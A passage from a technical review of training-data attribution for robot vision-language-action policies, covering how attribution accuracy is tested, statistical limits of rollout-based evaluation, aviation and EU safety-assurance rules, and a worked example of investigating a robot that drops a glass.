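Methods that estimate influence over the course of training need checkpoints saved along the way, which some language-model developers publish. The Pythia models, for example, come with 154 checkpoints each and a known training set of 300 billion tokens. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) used these to estimate influence throughout pretraining without retraining. Quirke and colleagues point out that someone who has only a model's final weights can use such methods only on their own fine-tuning.

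The data are also more varied than web text. According to Kadam and Parsa, Qwen-VLA, released in May 2026, learned from real robots, first-person human video, simulation, navigation data and image-text pairs. These sources don't all share a loss function, since a video of a person's hands has no robot actions to imitate. Raw scores from different sources would probably be even harder to compare than those from Stack Bowls and the other tasks. Ranking within each source wouldn't show whether one source was harmful as a whole.

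Attribution also has to account for the details of the training procedure. In one variant of π0.5, training the part of the network that produces actions does not change the vision-language part. An influence calculation that ignored this would attribute changes in the vision-language part to robot recordings that did not cause them.

The largest obstacle for outsiders is access to the data. Kadam and Parsa's survey describes the robot data for some leading models only as the developer's own mixture, so a laboratory that fine-tunes such a model would need the developer's help to investigate anything beyond the laboratory's own demonstrations. SmolVLA would be a more practical model to start with, because it has only about 0.45 billion parameters and its robot pretraining used 22,900 recordings from 481 community data sets. Researchers could remove one of those data sets, repeat the robot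 pretraining and compare the result with the effect the attribution method predicted.

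## How accurate are these attributions, and how would anyone know?

Xu and colleagues ranked 2,500 demonstrations for π0 with about a day of computation, though a fast ranking can still be wrong. The obvious check is to retrain without the blamed demonstrations, but attribution is meant to make that retraining unnecessary. Researchers therefore test attribution methods on a sample of retrained models, usually much smaller than the ones they care about, or on data where they already know which demonstrations are responsible.

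### Four tests of accuracy

The most literal test is to retrain without one example, repeat this for several others, and correlate the actual changes with the predicted ones. Removing a single example has a small effect, so measuring each one takes many training runs.

The linear datamodelling score (LDS) produces larger effects by changing many examples at once. Park and colleagues introduced it together with TRAK, and *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) describes it as the standard measure. Researchers draw equal-sized random subsets of the training data, often half of it. For each subset, they add up the attribution scores of its examples to predict a measurement, such as the loss on a test example. Then they train models on the subset with several seeds and average the actual measurement. The LDS is the rank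 correlation between the predictions and these averages. It is 1 if the method ranks all the subsets correctly and about 0 if it does no better than chance.

The LDS doesn't measure whether an attribution method predicts the right size of change, as the toy policy shows. Its demonstrations are 1, 1, 1 and 2, and its output is their mean, 1.25. Training on two of the 1s gives an output of 1.00, and training on a 1 and the 2 gives 1.50. The influence function predicts outputs of 1.125 and 1.375, so its predicted change from 1.25 is only half the actual change in each case. It still gets a perfect LDS because it puts the two outputs in the right order.

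If the effects of examples add up, the LDS also measures how accurate the individual scores are. If it is computed with ordinary rather than rank correlation, it then equals the correlation between the estimated and true effects of single examples. An LDS of 0.5 would mean the scores account for a quarter of the variation in those effects.

Another test is to plant a known flaw in the data and see whether the method finds it. Lee and colleagues did this by mixing failed demonstrations with successful ones. This test needs no retraining, but planted flaws tend to be obvious and affect many demonstrations, whereas a natural flaw might affect three out of 200.

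The retraining test measures whether the robot improves without the blamed demonstrations, which is what engineers care about most. It needs a comparison with a policy trained after removing the same number of demonstrations at random. Without this comparison, the loss of data can hide a good ranking, or a data set that is too repetitive can make a useless ranking look good.

No robot study seems to have published a leave-one-out correlation or an LDS. Agia and colleagues tested whether CUPID recovered known flaws, and Lee and colleagues did the same for QoQ. The ATHENA, DataMIL and TUCO studies compared their selections with random ones of the same size, and Agia and colleagues included random selection as a baseline. In Bookshelf, filtering the same data with either of two quality-based rankings hardly improved the policy, so CUPID's gain is unlikely to have come merely from having fewer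 demonstrations.

These tests are missing partly because they require training so many models. Vary and colleagues published a collection of retrained image classifiers that covers 300 subsets with 40 seeds each, or 12,000 training runs. But they also show how to correct for known biases in the LDS. In their experiments, this correction allowed 32 subsets to replace 96, and two seeds per subset to replace five. Agia and colleagues fine-tuned π0 for one task in about 15 hours on two consumer graphics processors. At that rate, 32 subsets with two seeds each would take about 1,900 GPU-hours, which is feasible for a well-equipped laboratory.

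### Results for image and language models

Early tests gave mixed results. Koh, Ang and colleagues found in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) that, in simple models, the predicted effects of removing groups of training examples correlated well with the actual effects, though the predicted sizes could be far off. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2021), by Basu, Pope and Feizi, reported that estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deep ones. In their 2022 work on the proximal response function, Bae and colleagues offered the explanation that the usual calculation tracks a different quantity from the result of retraining.

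Later work has produced much better estimates. Ilyas and Engstrom tested metagradients against TRAK and EK-FAC, an influence function that approximates the Hessian more carefully. The table combines their results with one from Vary and colleagues.

| Model | Data removed | Method | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| image classifier, trained from scratch | 1% | metagradients | 0.96 |
| the same | 1% | best older method | 0.25 |
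| Gemma-2B, fine-tuned | 1% | metagradients | 0.97 |
| the same | 1% | TRAK and EK-FAC | no better than chance |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | 50% | EK-FAC, averaged over ten models | 0.46 |

The Gemma-2B experiment is the closest to fine-tuning a VLA model. Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a pretrained language model with about two billion parameters, on examples of how to follow instructions. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. Agia and colleagues also used LoRA for π0, and Lee and colleagues used it for GR00T N1, another VLA model. TRAK did no better than chance in the Gemma-2B experiment, which is worrying because CUPID and ATHENA both rely on TRAK's combination of projected gradients and a Gauss–Newton matrix.

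This result is weaker evidence against TRAK and EK-FAC than it seems, because the test concerned one model, with the seed and data order fixed. Both methods predict the average over newly trained models, so they can't account for the quirks of a single run. The test also removed only 1% of the data, which makes the real effects small. The GPT-2 test used random halves of the data and several seeds, which suits the older methods better, and EK-FAC reached 0.46. Quirke and colleagues found a similar gap between metagradients and methods that need less compute when they compared them on a small fine-tuned language model.

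Metagradients are less accurate when more data is removed. In a set of 120 demonstrations, 1% is about one demonstration, so the near-perfect scores apply more to questions about single demonstrations than to curation, which often removes a third of the data or more. The tests also measured how well metagradients predict loss on exam questions and ordinary text. Nobody seems to have tested how well they predict a robot's success rate.

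The older methods also got the size of effects wrong. The predictions from TRAK and EK-FAC weren't of the right order of magnitude, so Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale them for plotting. A statement such as "removing this demonstration should raise the success rate by 0.15 percentage points" therefore deserves much less trust than the ranking it comes from.

### Chance in training

Some of the error in these tests comes from the retrained models. If two models trained on the same subset differ by chance, even a perfect attribution method can't predict both results. Vary and colleagues calculate how much this lowers the score:

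measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

R is the number of seeds per subset, and λ is the variance due to the seed divided by the variance due to the choice of subset. For the image classifier trained from scratch, λ was 3.43, so a perfect method would score only about 0.48 with one seed per subset and 0.77 with five. For the two language models, which started from pretrained weights, λ was 0.19 and 0.39. With five seeds, even the higher value lowers a perfect method's score by less than 4%, so chance in training explains very little of the gap between EK-FAC's 0.46 and a perfect score.

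A low λ for fine-tuning is encouraging for VLA models, but it applies to a smooth measurement of the model's output. Measured success rates also include noise from the rollouts. Suppose policies trained on different halves of the demonstrations have true success rates around 50%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If engineers test each policy with 25 rollouts, rollout noise alone makes λ equal to 4, and a perfect method would score 0.45. With 100 rollouts, it would score 0.71.

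The LDS seems fairly repeatable on small models. *dattri* (2024), which presents a software library for attribution, reports small error bars for two image classifiers across five training seeds and five sets of random subsets, except for methods that scored close to zero. But a stable average over many examples doesn't guarantee a stable score for each example.

The true effect of removing a training example also depends partly on chance. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) found that it varies with the initial weights and the make-up of the training batches. The paper recommends treating each score as a distribution and using its spread to decide whether to trust the score. For a robot, this would mean scoring the demonstrations with several separately trained policies and doubting any sign of harm that appears with only one of them.

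An effect may not show up in the average at all. Mlodozeniec and colleagues show that some training examples drastically change the distribution of a measurement over training runs without necessarily changing its mean. Suppose every policy trained without a particular demonstration reaches 1.0, while half of those trained with it reach 0.8 and half reach 1.2. The average reach is 1.0 in both cases, but with an obstacle at 1.1, the demonstration raises the failure rate from 0% to 50%. A method that predicted the average reach perfectly would score this demonstration zero.

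Removing a demonstration and retraining on the rest can also miss part of its effect, because it may have influenced which demonstrations were recorded later. In some systems, a person takes over when the policy is about to make a mistake, and the correction becomes a new demonstration. An early demonstration affects which mistakes the policy makes, and so which corrections are added to the data. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) makes the same point about learners in general and argues that attribution should also measure the effect on future data.

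### Too few rollouts and wrong labels

CUPID needs rollouts to compute its scores as well as to test the result. Agia and colleagues varied the number used for scoring from 1 to 100 and looked at the quality labels of the demonstrations CUPID kept. The mix of labels stabilized after 25 to 50 rollouts on Lift and Square, and after 50 to 100 on Transport, the hardest of the three tasks. They used 25 rollouts for the real-robot tasks.

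This shows that more rollouts would not have changed the overall quality of the selection much. The ranking could still be wrong, since a biased estimate also settles with enough data. Individual demonstrations may also still have been changing rank, because swapping two of equal quality leaves the pattern unchanged.

The scores also depend on correct labels for success and failure. A person can watch 25 rollouts, but a laboratory with thousands might use a vision-language model to judge the videos. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 such judges on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 sources. The best judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, which is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures it labeled correctly. Guessing scores 0.5. On assembly tasks, where success depends on small details of contact, no judge scored above 0.60. Models built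 specifically to detect robot failures did worse than all but the smallest of the general-purpose models.

If a judge's errors are random, the measured difference between two policies shrinks by a factor of

2 × (balanced accuracy) − 1

At 0.77, the factor is 0.54, so a real difference of 8 percentage points looks like one of about 4, and detecting it takes three to four times as many rollouts. At 0.60, the factor is 0.2, and detecting the difference takes about 25 times as many rollouts. Random errors would shrink all of CUPID's scores in the same proportion, making the ranking noisier but not biased.

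Real judges make systematic errors, which are worse. Navasardyan and colleagues found that the models tend to label ambiguous attempts as successes, for example when a gripper looks closed but never touched the object. CUPID would then raise the scores of the demonstrations that led to the missed grasp. In the earlier example with one failure and one success, demonstration A scored −0.30 and B scored +0.25. If a judge labels the failure a success, A scores +0.50 and B +0.35, so the harmful demonstration ranks above B.

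*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour and found that the fewer resources a method's judgments require, and the earlier and more often it produces them, the less they reveal about whether the robot did the task. Simulation is a partial exception because a program can read the objects' final positions directly, which makes attribution easier to test in simulation than on a real robot.

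### When is an improvement real?

Small improvements take many rollouts to confirm. Suppose curation raises a policy's success rate from 80% to 82%. Engineers would need about 6,000 rollouts of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. At 50 seconds per rollout, testing both policies on one robot arm would take a week of nonstop running. With 25 rollouts per policy, a common number on real robots, they could reliably detect only differences of about 35 percentage points or more.

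The table applies a standard test for comparing two proportions to the main real-robot results. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two policies were equally good. The last column also assumes that the true success rates of policies trained on the same data with different seeds have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points.

| Comparison | Successes | p, same seed effect | p, seeds vary |
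|---|---|---|---|
| ATHENA's selection against all data | 102 and 90 of 150 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| ATHENA's selection against a random one | 102 and 75 of 150 | 0.002 | 0.05 |
| Bookshelf, CUPID's selection against all data | 21 and 11 of 25 | 0.003 | 0.009 |

ATHENA's improvement over training on the full data could easily be due to chance for this robot. The results are compatible with anything from a loss of about 3 percentage points to a gain of about 19, even before accounting for variation between seeds. The improvement over random removal is much better supported, which suggests that the ranking contains real information.

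Bookshelf has a sixth as many trials per policy, but the difference is five times as large. An exact test is safer with so few trials, and it gives a p-value of about 0.007 instead of 0.003, which is still strong evidence.

The standard deviation of 5 points is a guess, and the true figure matters a lot. The real-robot results for CUPID and ATHENA appear to come from one training run per data set, so they can't be used to estimate it. The average over twelve tasks in HIVE-Bench varied by less than 2 points between seeds, and variation that small would leave the p-values almost unchanged. But the four copies of Cowling's VLA model differed much more in how often they started moving, with an estimated standard deviation of roughly 33 points after allowing for chance in the rollouts. If the success rate in Bookshelf varied that much, two policies trained on identical data would often differ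 by 40 points.

Engineers have to train several policies on each data set to solve this problem, because more rollouts of the same two policies only measure those two more precisely. If the number of rollouts is fixed, spreading them over more training runs is usually better, as long as the extra training is affordable.

Trying several cutoffs also makes a false positive more likely. Xu and colleagues tested removing five different amounts of demonstrations in simulation. If curation had no effect and the five tests were independent, there would be a 23% chance that at least one looked significant at the 5% level. The real figure will differ because the tests share data and a baseline, but the best cutoff's result still needs to be confirmed in new rollouts.

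### A rough ranking can improve a robot

Much of this matters less for curation, which only has to rank helpful demonstrations above harmful ones, as Agia and colleagues argue. A simple calculation supports them. Suppose engineers have 200 demonstrations whose true effects add up and follow a bell curve, and the scores have a correlation of r with those effects. Removing the worst-scoring demonstrations then gives, on average, a fraction r of the benefit that a perfect ranking would give over random removal. The table also gives the probability that the single worst-scoring demonstration is truly among the most harmful 5%.

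| Correlation (r) | Share of the possible benefit | Worst-scoring demonstration is truly in the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 25% | 16% |
| 0.46 | 46% | about a third |
| 0.96 | 96% | 99% |

With a correlation of 0.46, curation gets almost half of the possible benefit, which may be well worth having. But an investigator who names the worst-scoring demonstration as one of the ten most harmful would be wrong about two times in three. Curation averages over many demonstrations, so errors in opposite directions partly cancel, which can't happen when the claim is about a single demonstration.

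Claims about groups are in between in reliability. Suppose 40 demonstrations share a strategy and their true effects average one standard deviation worse than those of the rest. With r at 0.46, their average score would be 0.46 standard deviations lower, more than three times the random error of 0.14 in an average of 40 scores. This fits the results on TuckBox and Bookshelf, where CUPID correctly identified groups. However, the calculation assumes the errors are independent. Similar demonstrations have similar gradients, so a method may well make the same error across a whole group.

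Counting successes is rarely a practical way to confirm that a single demonstration contributed to a failure, because removing one demonstration usually changes the success rate too little. It would be easier to measure how often the policy produces the failing action. Engineers could save the camera images and joint positions from just before the failure, train several policies with and without the suspected demonstration, and have each policy generate a thousand actions from the saved data. This takes only computation, since the robot doesn't have to move. It would test whether the demonstration made the failing action more likely, but not whether the robot would have succeeded after a different action.

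## What could attribution contribute to a robot safety case?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) describes the usual parts of an assurance case, the more general form of this argument, and applies them to a digital model of UK airspace. The top-level goal claim might be that a robot can safely clear tables in a canteen. The context describes the robot, the people near it and its workplace. Narrower claims and evidence support the goal claim, and the developers write down the assumptions behind their argument.

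Attribution could support the narrow claim that the engineers found out why an earlier failure happened and corrected the cause. It can't do much for the goal claim, because knowing which demonstrations shaped a policy doesn't show how often the policy fails. Only testing can reveal the failure rate. If a robot completes about 3,000 representative runs without a failure, its developers can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than one run in 1,000. At 50 seconds per run, the test takes about 42 hours.

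### Data traceability in aviation

*Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, a 2024 concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), sets out in some detail how developers might argue that a trained network is safe. It covers AI that assists people or works under their supervision. Conventional assurance checks software against requirements at each stage of development. EASA's approach, learning assurance, adds requirements for the data and the training process, which developers must show they have met. The guidance is written for aviation, but a robotics company could borrow much of it.

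Developers following this guidance must be able to trace their data from its origin through every processing step and show that each step is reproducible. They must also keep the data sets behind a finished model under version control, along with the tools that transformed them. Cowling, for example, cut the idle opening from every demonstration. A developer doing the same under this guidance would keep the original recordings, the program that trimmed them, the trimmed copies and a list of which version each policy was trained on.

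Such records wouldn't show what effect a recording had on the policy. EASA's guidance on explanations is more relevant to attribution. EASA tells developers to choose methods that meet the needs of engineers, certification authorities and safety investigators. The examples for image networks include saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected the output, and inputs that strongly activate particular parts of the network. None of the examples links an output to training data, but EASA calls the list illustrative and expects it to change, so a developer could propose attribution. One stated purpose of the explanations is to detect bias that remains in a trained model, and CUPID did something similar when it identified the horizontal pulls in Bookshelf.

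When a laboratory fine-tunes a pretrained model, EASA applies the data requirements to the fine-tuning data and tells developers to pay attention to the original model's documentation and version. If data come from outside, the developer may treat a later stage as their origin if it explains how the source was managed up to that point. The documented history could therefore begin well after the original recordings were made, and outsiders often can't obtain those recordings for attribution either.

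The 2024 paper is guidance, and binding rules are still being developed. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications, NPA 2025-07, in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, a second proposal, planned for 2026, was to adapt them to each area of aviation. In June 2026, EASA released a draft third issue of the concept paper and took comments until 12 August. The draft adds systems that operate with no person present, which are closer to a robot arm working alone.

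Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, are writing an industry standard for machine learning in aircraft systems (ARP6983 at SAE, ED-324 at EUROCAE). In August 2025, they were aiming to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, now lists it as a draft due on 31 December 2026, with supporting documents to follow in June 2027.

*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that there are no regulatory guidelines yet on which tools and methods to use to meet EASA's objectives. A developer who wanted to use attribution would therefore have to justify the choice without much official help.

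### Rules for robots

Robot arms fall under other rules. ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, was revised in 2025 and includes requirements for safety functions such as protective stops. The EU's Machinery Regulation requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. Under both, much depends on whether the learned policy performs a safety function. If a separate, conventionally programmed system stops the arm whenever a person comes too close, the arm is less likely to hit and hurt someone when the policy makes a mistake. That system wouldn't stop the arm from dropping a glass or tipping over a pan of hot water.

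The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, which can include AI used as a safety component of a product, to document the origin of their training data and examine the data for biases and gaps. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that the EU Council approved amendments to the Act in June. These postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

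None of the data requirements described here calls for training-data attribution. Good records are enough to document where data came from. Attribution would be more useful when a developer searches for biases and gaps and has to decide which of a data set's many peculiarities matter.

EASA suggests counting the examples for each combination of operating conditions. In Agia and colleagues' Bookshelf data, the count for a lone book against a dark background would have been zero, which would have revealed the correlation that misled the robot without using gradients. But this only works if someone has listed background as a condition. Attribution could suggest conditions that people left off the list.

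### Tracing a requirement to code or to demonstrations

Traceability has a stricter meaning in conventional aviation software. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) describes the rules in DO-178C, the main standard for such software. If a failure could cause a catastrophic accident, developers must trace every system requirement through two levels of software requirements to source code and test cases. They must also trace every piece of code back to a requirement, because code without one might do something nobody intended.

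Suppose a conventional program controls a gripper, and one requirement is that it must not open while the arm is moving. If the gripper drops a glass, an investigator can look up the requirement and read the lines of code that check the arm's speed. If the code compares a speed in metres per second with a limit in centimetres per second, the investigator has found a fault and can predict fairly well what correcting it will do.

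In a learned policy, the tendency to keep the gripper closed comes from many weights and many demonstrations. An attribution method might score each of 2,500 demonstrations by how much it raises the chance of the gripper opening early, and almost none would score exactly zero. If the true effects follow a bell curve centred on zero, the 25 demonstrations with the largest effects account for only about 4% of the total absolute effect. A demonstration's score also depends on the rest of the data and on the training seed, whereas a faulty comparison in source code stays in the same place each time the program is compiled.

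The link between a requirement and its code also records a decision, because someone wrote the code to meet that requirement, whereas an attribution score is an estimate made after training. Robotics developers could record decisions about data too. For example, they could require at least 50 demonstrations with a glass near the edge of the table, tag the recordings that count toward this requirement and link them to a test with a glass in that position.

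Developers could then use attribution to check whether the tagged recordings affect what the robot does in the test. If these recordings have no more influence than others, the policy may not be using the feature they were meant to teach, even though the developers formally met the requirement. Low influence could also mean that other recordings already teach the same thing. To find out, the developers would have to retrain the policy without the tagged recordings.

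### Investigating a dropped glass

Suppose a robot that clears tables drops a glass at a customer's site. Its developers fine-tuned the policy on 600 demonstrations, all successful.

Tracing a failure begins with saving everything needed to repeat the run, including the camera images, joint positions, commands, software version, policy weights, data set and training settings. EASA's guidance for accident investigation likewise calls for recordings that let investigators reconstruct a system's inputs and outputs in order. For a diffusion or flow-matching policy, the log must also include the random noise from which each action started, because the same images can lead to a different action if the noise changes.

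Next, they put the table and the glass back as they were and run the saved policy many times. One repeat would mean little, because outcomes often changed when Cowling repeated tests of the same policies. If a failure happens in 5% of runs, they need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the robot drops the glass in 24 of 40 runs from this position but rarely from others, the developers know that the failure is repeatable, and they have the mix of successes and failures that CUPID needs.

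Before scoring any demonstrations, they check the hardware. They feed the saved images and joint positions back into the saved policy to see whether it gave the command to open the gripper. If it didn't, the fault is probably in other software or in the gripper. If it did, its inputs could still have been wrong, for example because someone had knocked a camera sideways. Comparing the images with older ones from the same camera, or repeating the runs on a second arm, would help to rule this out.

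The developers then score the demonstrations using several policies trained with different seeds. Suppose many of the worst-ranked demonstrations show the operator letting go of the glass slightly above the table. This worked for the operator, but the robot lets go a little higher.

Besides the ranking, the developers need a rule that defines the group, such as "the gripper starts to open more than one centimetre above the table". Someone who hasn't seen the scores should be able to apply it to all 600 recordings. If the rule picks out 50 recordings, all 50 stay in the group, including any with good scores. If the developers removed only the badly scored ones from the training data, they would be testing the ranking and not their explanation.

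Developers should also write down in advance which results would count against the explanation. EASA similarly advises that, when checking whether data are representative, developers should first set the requirements for choosing and verifying a statistical technique, to avoid confirmation bias.

The main experiment compares policies trained on three data sets: all 600 demonstrations, the 550 outside the group, and the 550 left after removing 50 at random. The random 50 should match the group in length, operator and type of glass, and the developers should draw a new set for each seed. The developers chose the original policy for investigation because it failed, so they should also train new policies on all 600 demonstrations. These may fail less often by chance, and without this comparison the developers could mistake that difference for an effect of removing the group.

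The table shows how they might interpret some possible failure rates, averaged over seeds.

| All data | Random 50 removed | Group removed | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 20% | the group contributed to the failure |
| 60% | 20% | 20% | removing this much data helps, whichever recordings go |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | wrong group, missing demonstrations or a cause outside the data |
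| 20% | 20% | 20% | the original policy was unlucky in training |

With five seeds per data set and 40 rollouts per policy, this takes 15 training runs and 600 rollouts. The rollouts would take a little over eight hours on one arm. If the policy is π0 and each fine-tuning run takes as long as Agia and colleagues' did, the training would need about 450 GPU-hours.

Many companies can afford that, but the experiment can only detect large effects. If the true failure rates of policies trained on the same data have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, it has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 26 points between two of the data sets. Doubling the rollouts per policy would lower the detectable difference to about 23 points. Doubling the number of seeds instead would lower it to about 17 points with the same number of rollouts, but would take twice as much training.

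Finally, the developers run the new policy on all their tests, including those unrelated to the dropped glass. The 50 removed recordings may have included most of the ones showing wine glasses, for instance, so the robot might now put tumblers down safely but knock over stemmed glasses.

Some of these steps have much better published support than others, and no published investigation seems to combine them all.

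| Step | Published support |
|---|---|
| save the run, policy and data version | called for in EASA's guidance |
| reproduce the failure | Cowling's repeated tests show why it takes many runs |
| rule out hardware | no robot attribution study seems to have tested this |
| score the demonstrations | CUPID and ATHENA did this on real robots |
| define a group | partial, since CUPID's experimenters had built the groups into the data |
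| retrain without the group | partial, since these studies removed the worst-ranked demonstrations |
| compare with random removal | several studies, but mostly with one seed on real robots |
| look for new failures | partial, since ATHENA's simulated tests covered all 50 tasks |

### Does the attribution tool need qualification?

Regulators may ask why they should trust the attribution software itself. Tool qualification means producing evidence that a tool is reliable enough for its job. *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026) suggests that an AI-based tool may not need qualification if people fully and independently verify its output. If they rely on the output in safety-related work without that check, EASA suggests qualifying the tool to a level that matches the risk.

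By this reasoning, an attribution tool that only suggests where to look probably doesn't need qualification. In the dropped-glass investigation, the scores led to an explanation, but the retrained policies provided the evidence for it. A wrong suggestion would waste time and computation, and the experiment would probably show that it was wrong.

However, the tool would need qualification if the developers used low scores as evidence that the other 550 demonstrations were harmless. Retraining without the flagged group doesn't check the rest, so a mistake there could go unnoticed until the robot failed again. The accuracy results so far are too weak to support this use. In a safety case, attribution is easier to use for finding problems than for arguing that none are left.

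Automatic curation is harder to classify. If developers always delete the worst-scoring tenth of their demonstrations before training, the attribution tool becomes part of the process that produces the policy. In its guidance, EASA tells developers to document how far they rely on their training environment and to qualify it accordingly. They would also have to make the deletion reproducible, which they could do by saving the random seeds and a list of the deleted demonstrations. But with another seed, the tool might have deleted quite different demonstrations, so repeating the deletion doesn't show that it was a good one.

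### The retrained policy is a new policy

Retraining can change the robot's behaviour in any situation, including those unrelated to the original failure. If the old policy had completed 3,000 runs without a failure before the accident, those runs don't directly show how often the new one fails. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) proposes that providers update the assurance case whenever they retrain a model or change how they process its data. Providers would also decide in advance which changes are significant enough to require a new evaluation.

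A strict rule would mean another 42 hours of testing after every retraining. Developers might argue for a shorter test if the old and new policies choose nearly the same actions on thousands of saved images. This would be useful evidence, but small differences in action can compound over a run, and the saved images might not include the situations where the new policy goes wrong. EASA's guidance doesn't currently accept systems that keep learning while in use. Under a similar rule for robots, developers could collect corrections from customers' sites, but they would have to release each retrained policy as a separate, fixed version.

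Testing a new policy takes time and effort, so developers might consider corrections that leave the old one unchanged. A conventional program could block the gripper from opening until a sensor detects that the glass is resting on the table. This would prevent the early release regardless of what the policy learned from the demonstrations. More of the earlier test results would remain relevant, although the developers would still have to test the combined system. They could also add a runtime monitor. Agia developed monitors that detect impending failures from inconsistent actions or a lack of progress, without needing examples of failure to learn from.

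Attribution can help developers choose between these corrections. If removing a clearly defined group of demonstrations prevents the failure in most retrained policies, changing the data is promising. Developers might re-record those 50 demonstrations with a later release, so that the robot keeps its practice with wine glasses. If no removal helps, a block on the gripper may be better while developers record new demonstrations or look for another cause.

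### Stopping at the first plausible culprit

If a robot dropped a glass because its gripper's fingers had worn smooth, attribution would still rank some demonstrations worst, and they would probably show glasses in similar positions. Engineers under pressure to get the robot working again could easily come up with a plausible explanation based on those demonstrations.

A team can measure how easily attribution results mislead people by creating a failure with a known cause. For example, the team could put smooth tape on the gripper's fingers, let the robot drop some glasses and use attribution to score the demonstrations. If colleagues who don't know about the tape are convinced that the worst-ranked demonstrations explain the failure, the team should be more sceptical of similar explanations in real investigations.

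Investigators can stop too early even when an attribution is correct. EASA describes the aim of an official safety investigation as preventing future accidents, not establishing the responsibility of individuals. Demonstrations often have an operator's name attached, so people can easily read a ranked list of them as a ranking of operators. The operator who let go of the glasses early never broke one, and investigators also need to ask why the recording instructions allowed early releases, why the tests before delivery never included a glass in that position, and why nothing stopped the gripper from opening in mid-air.
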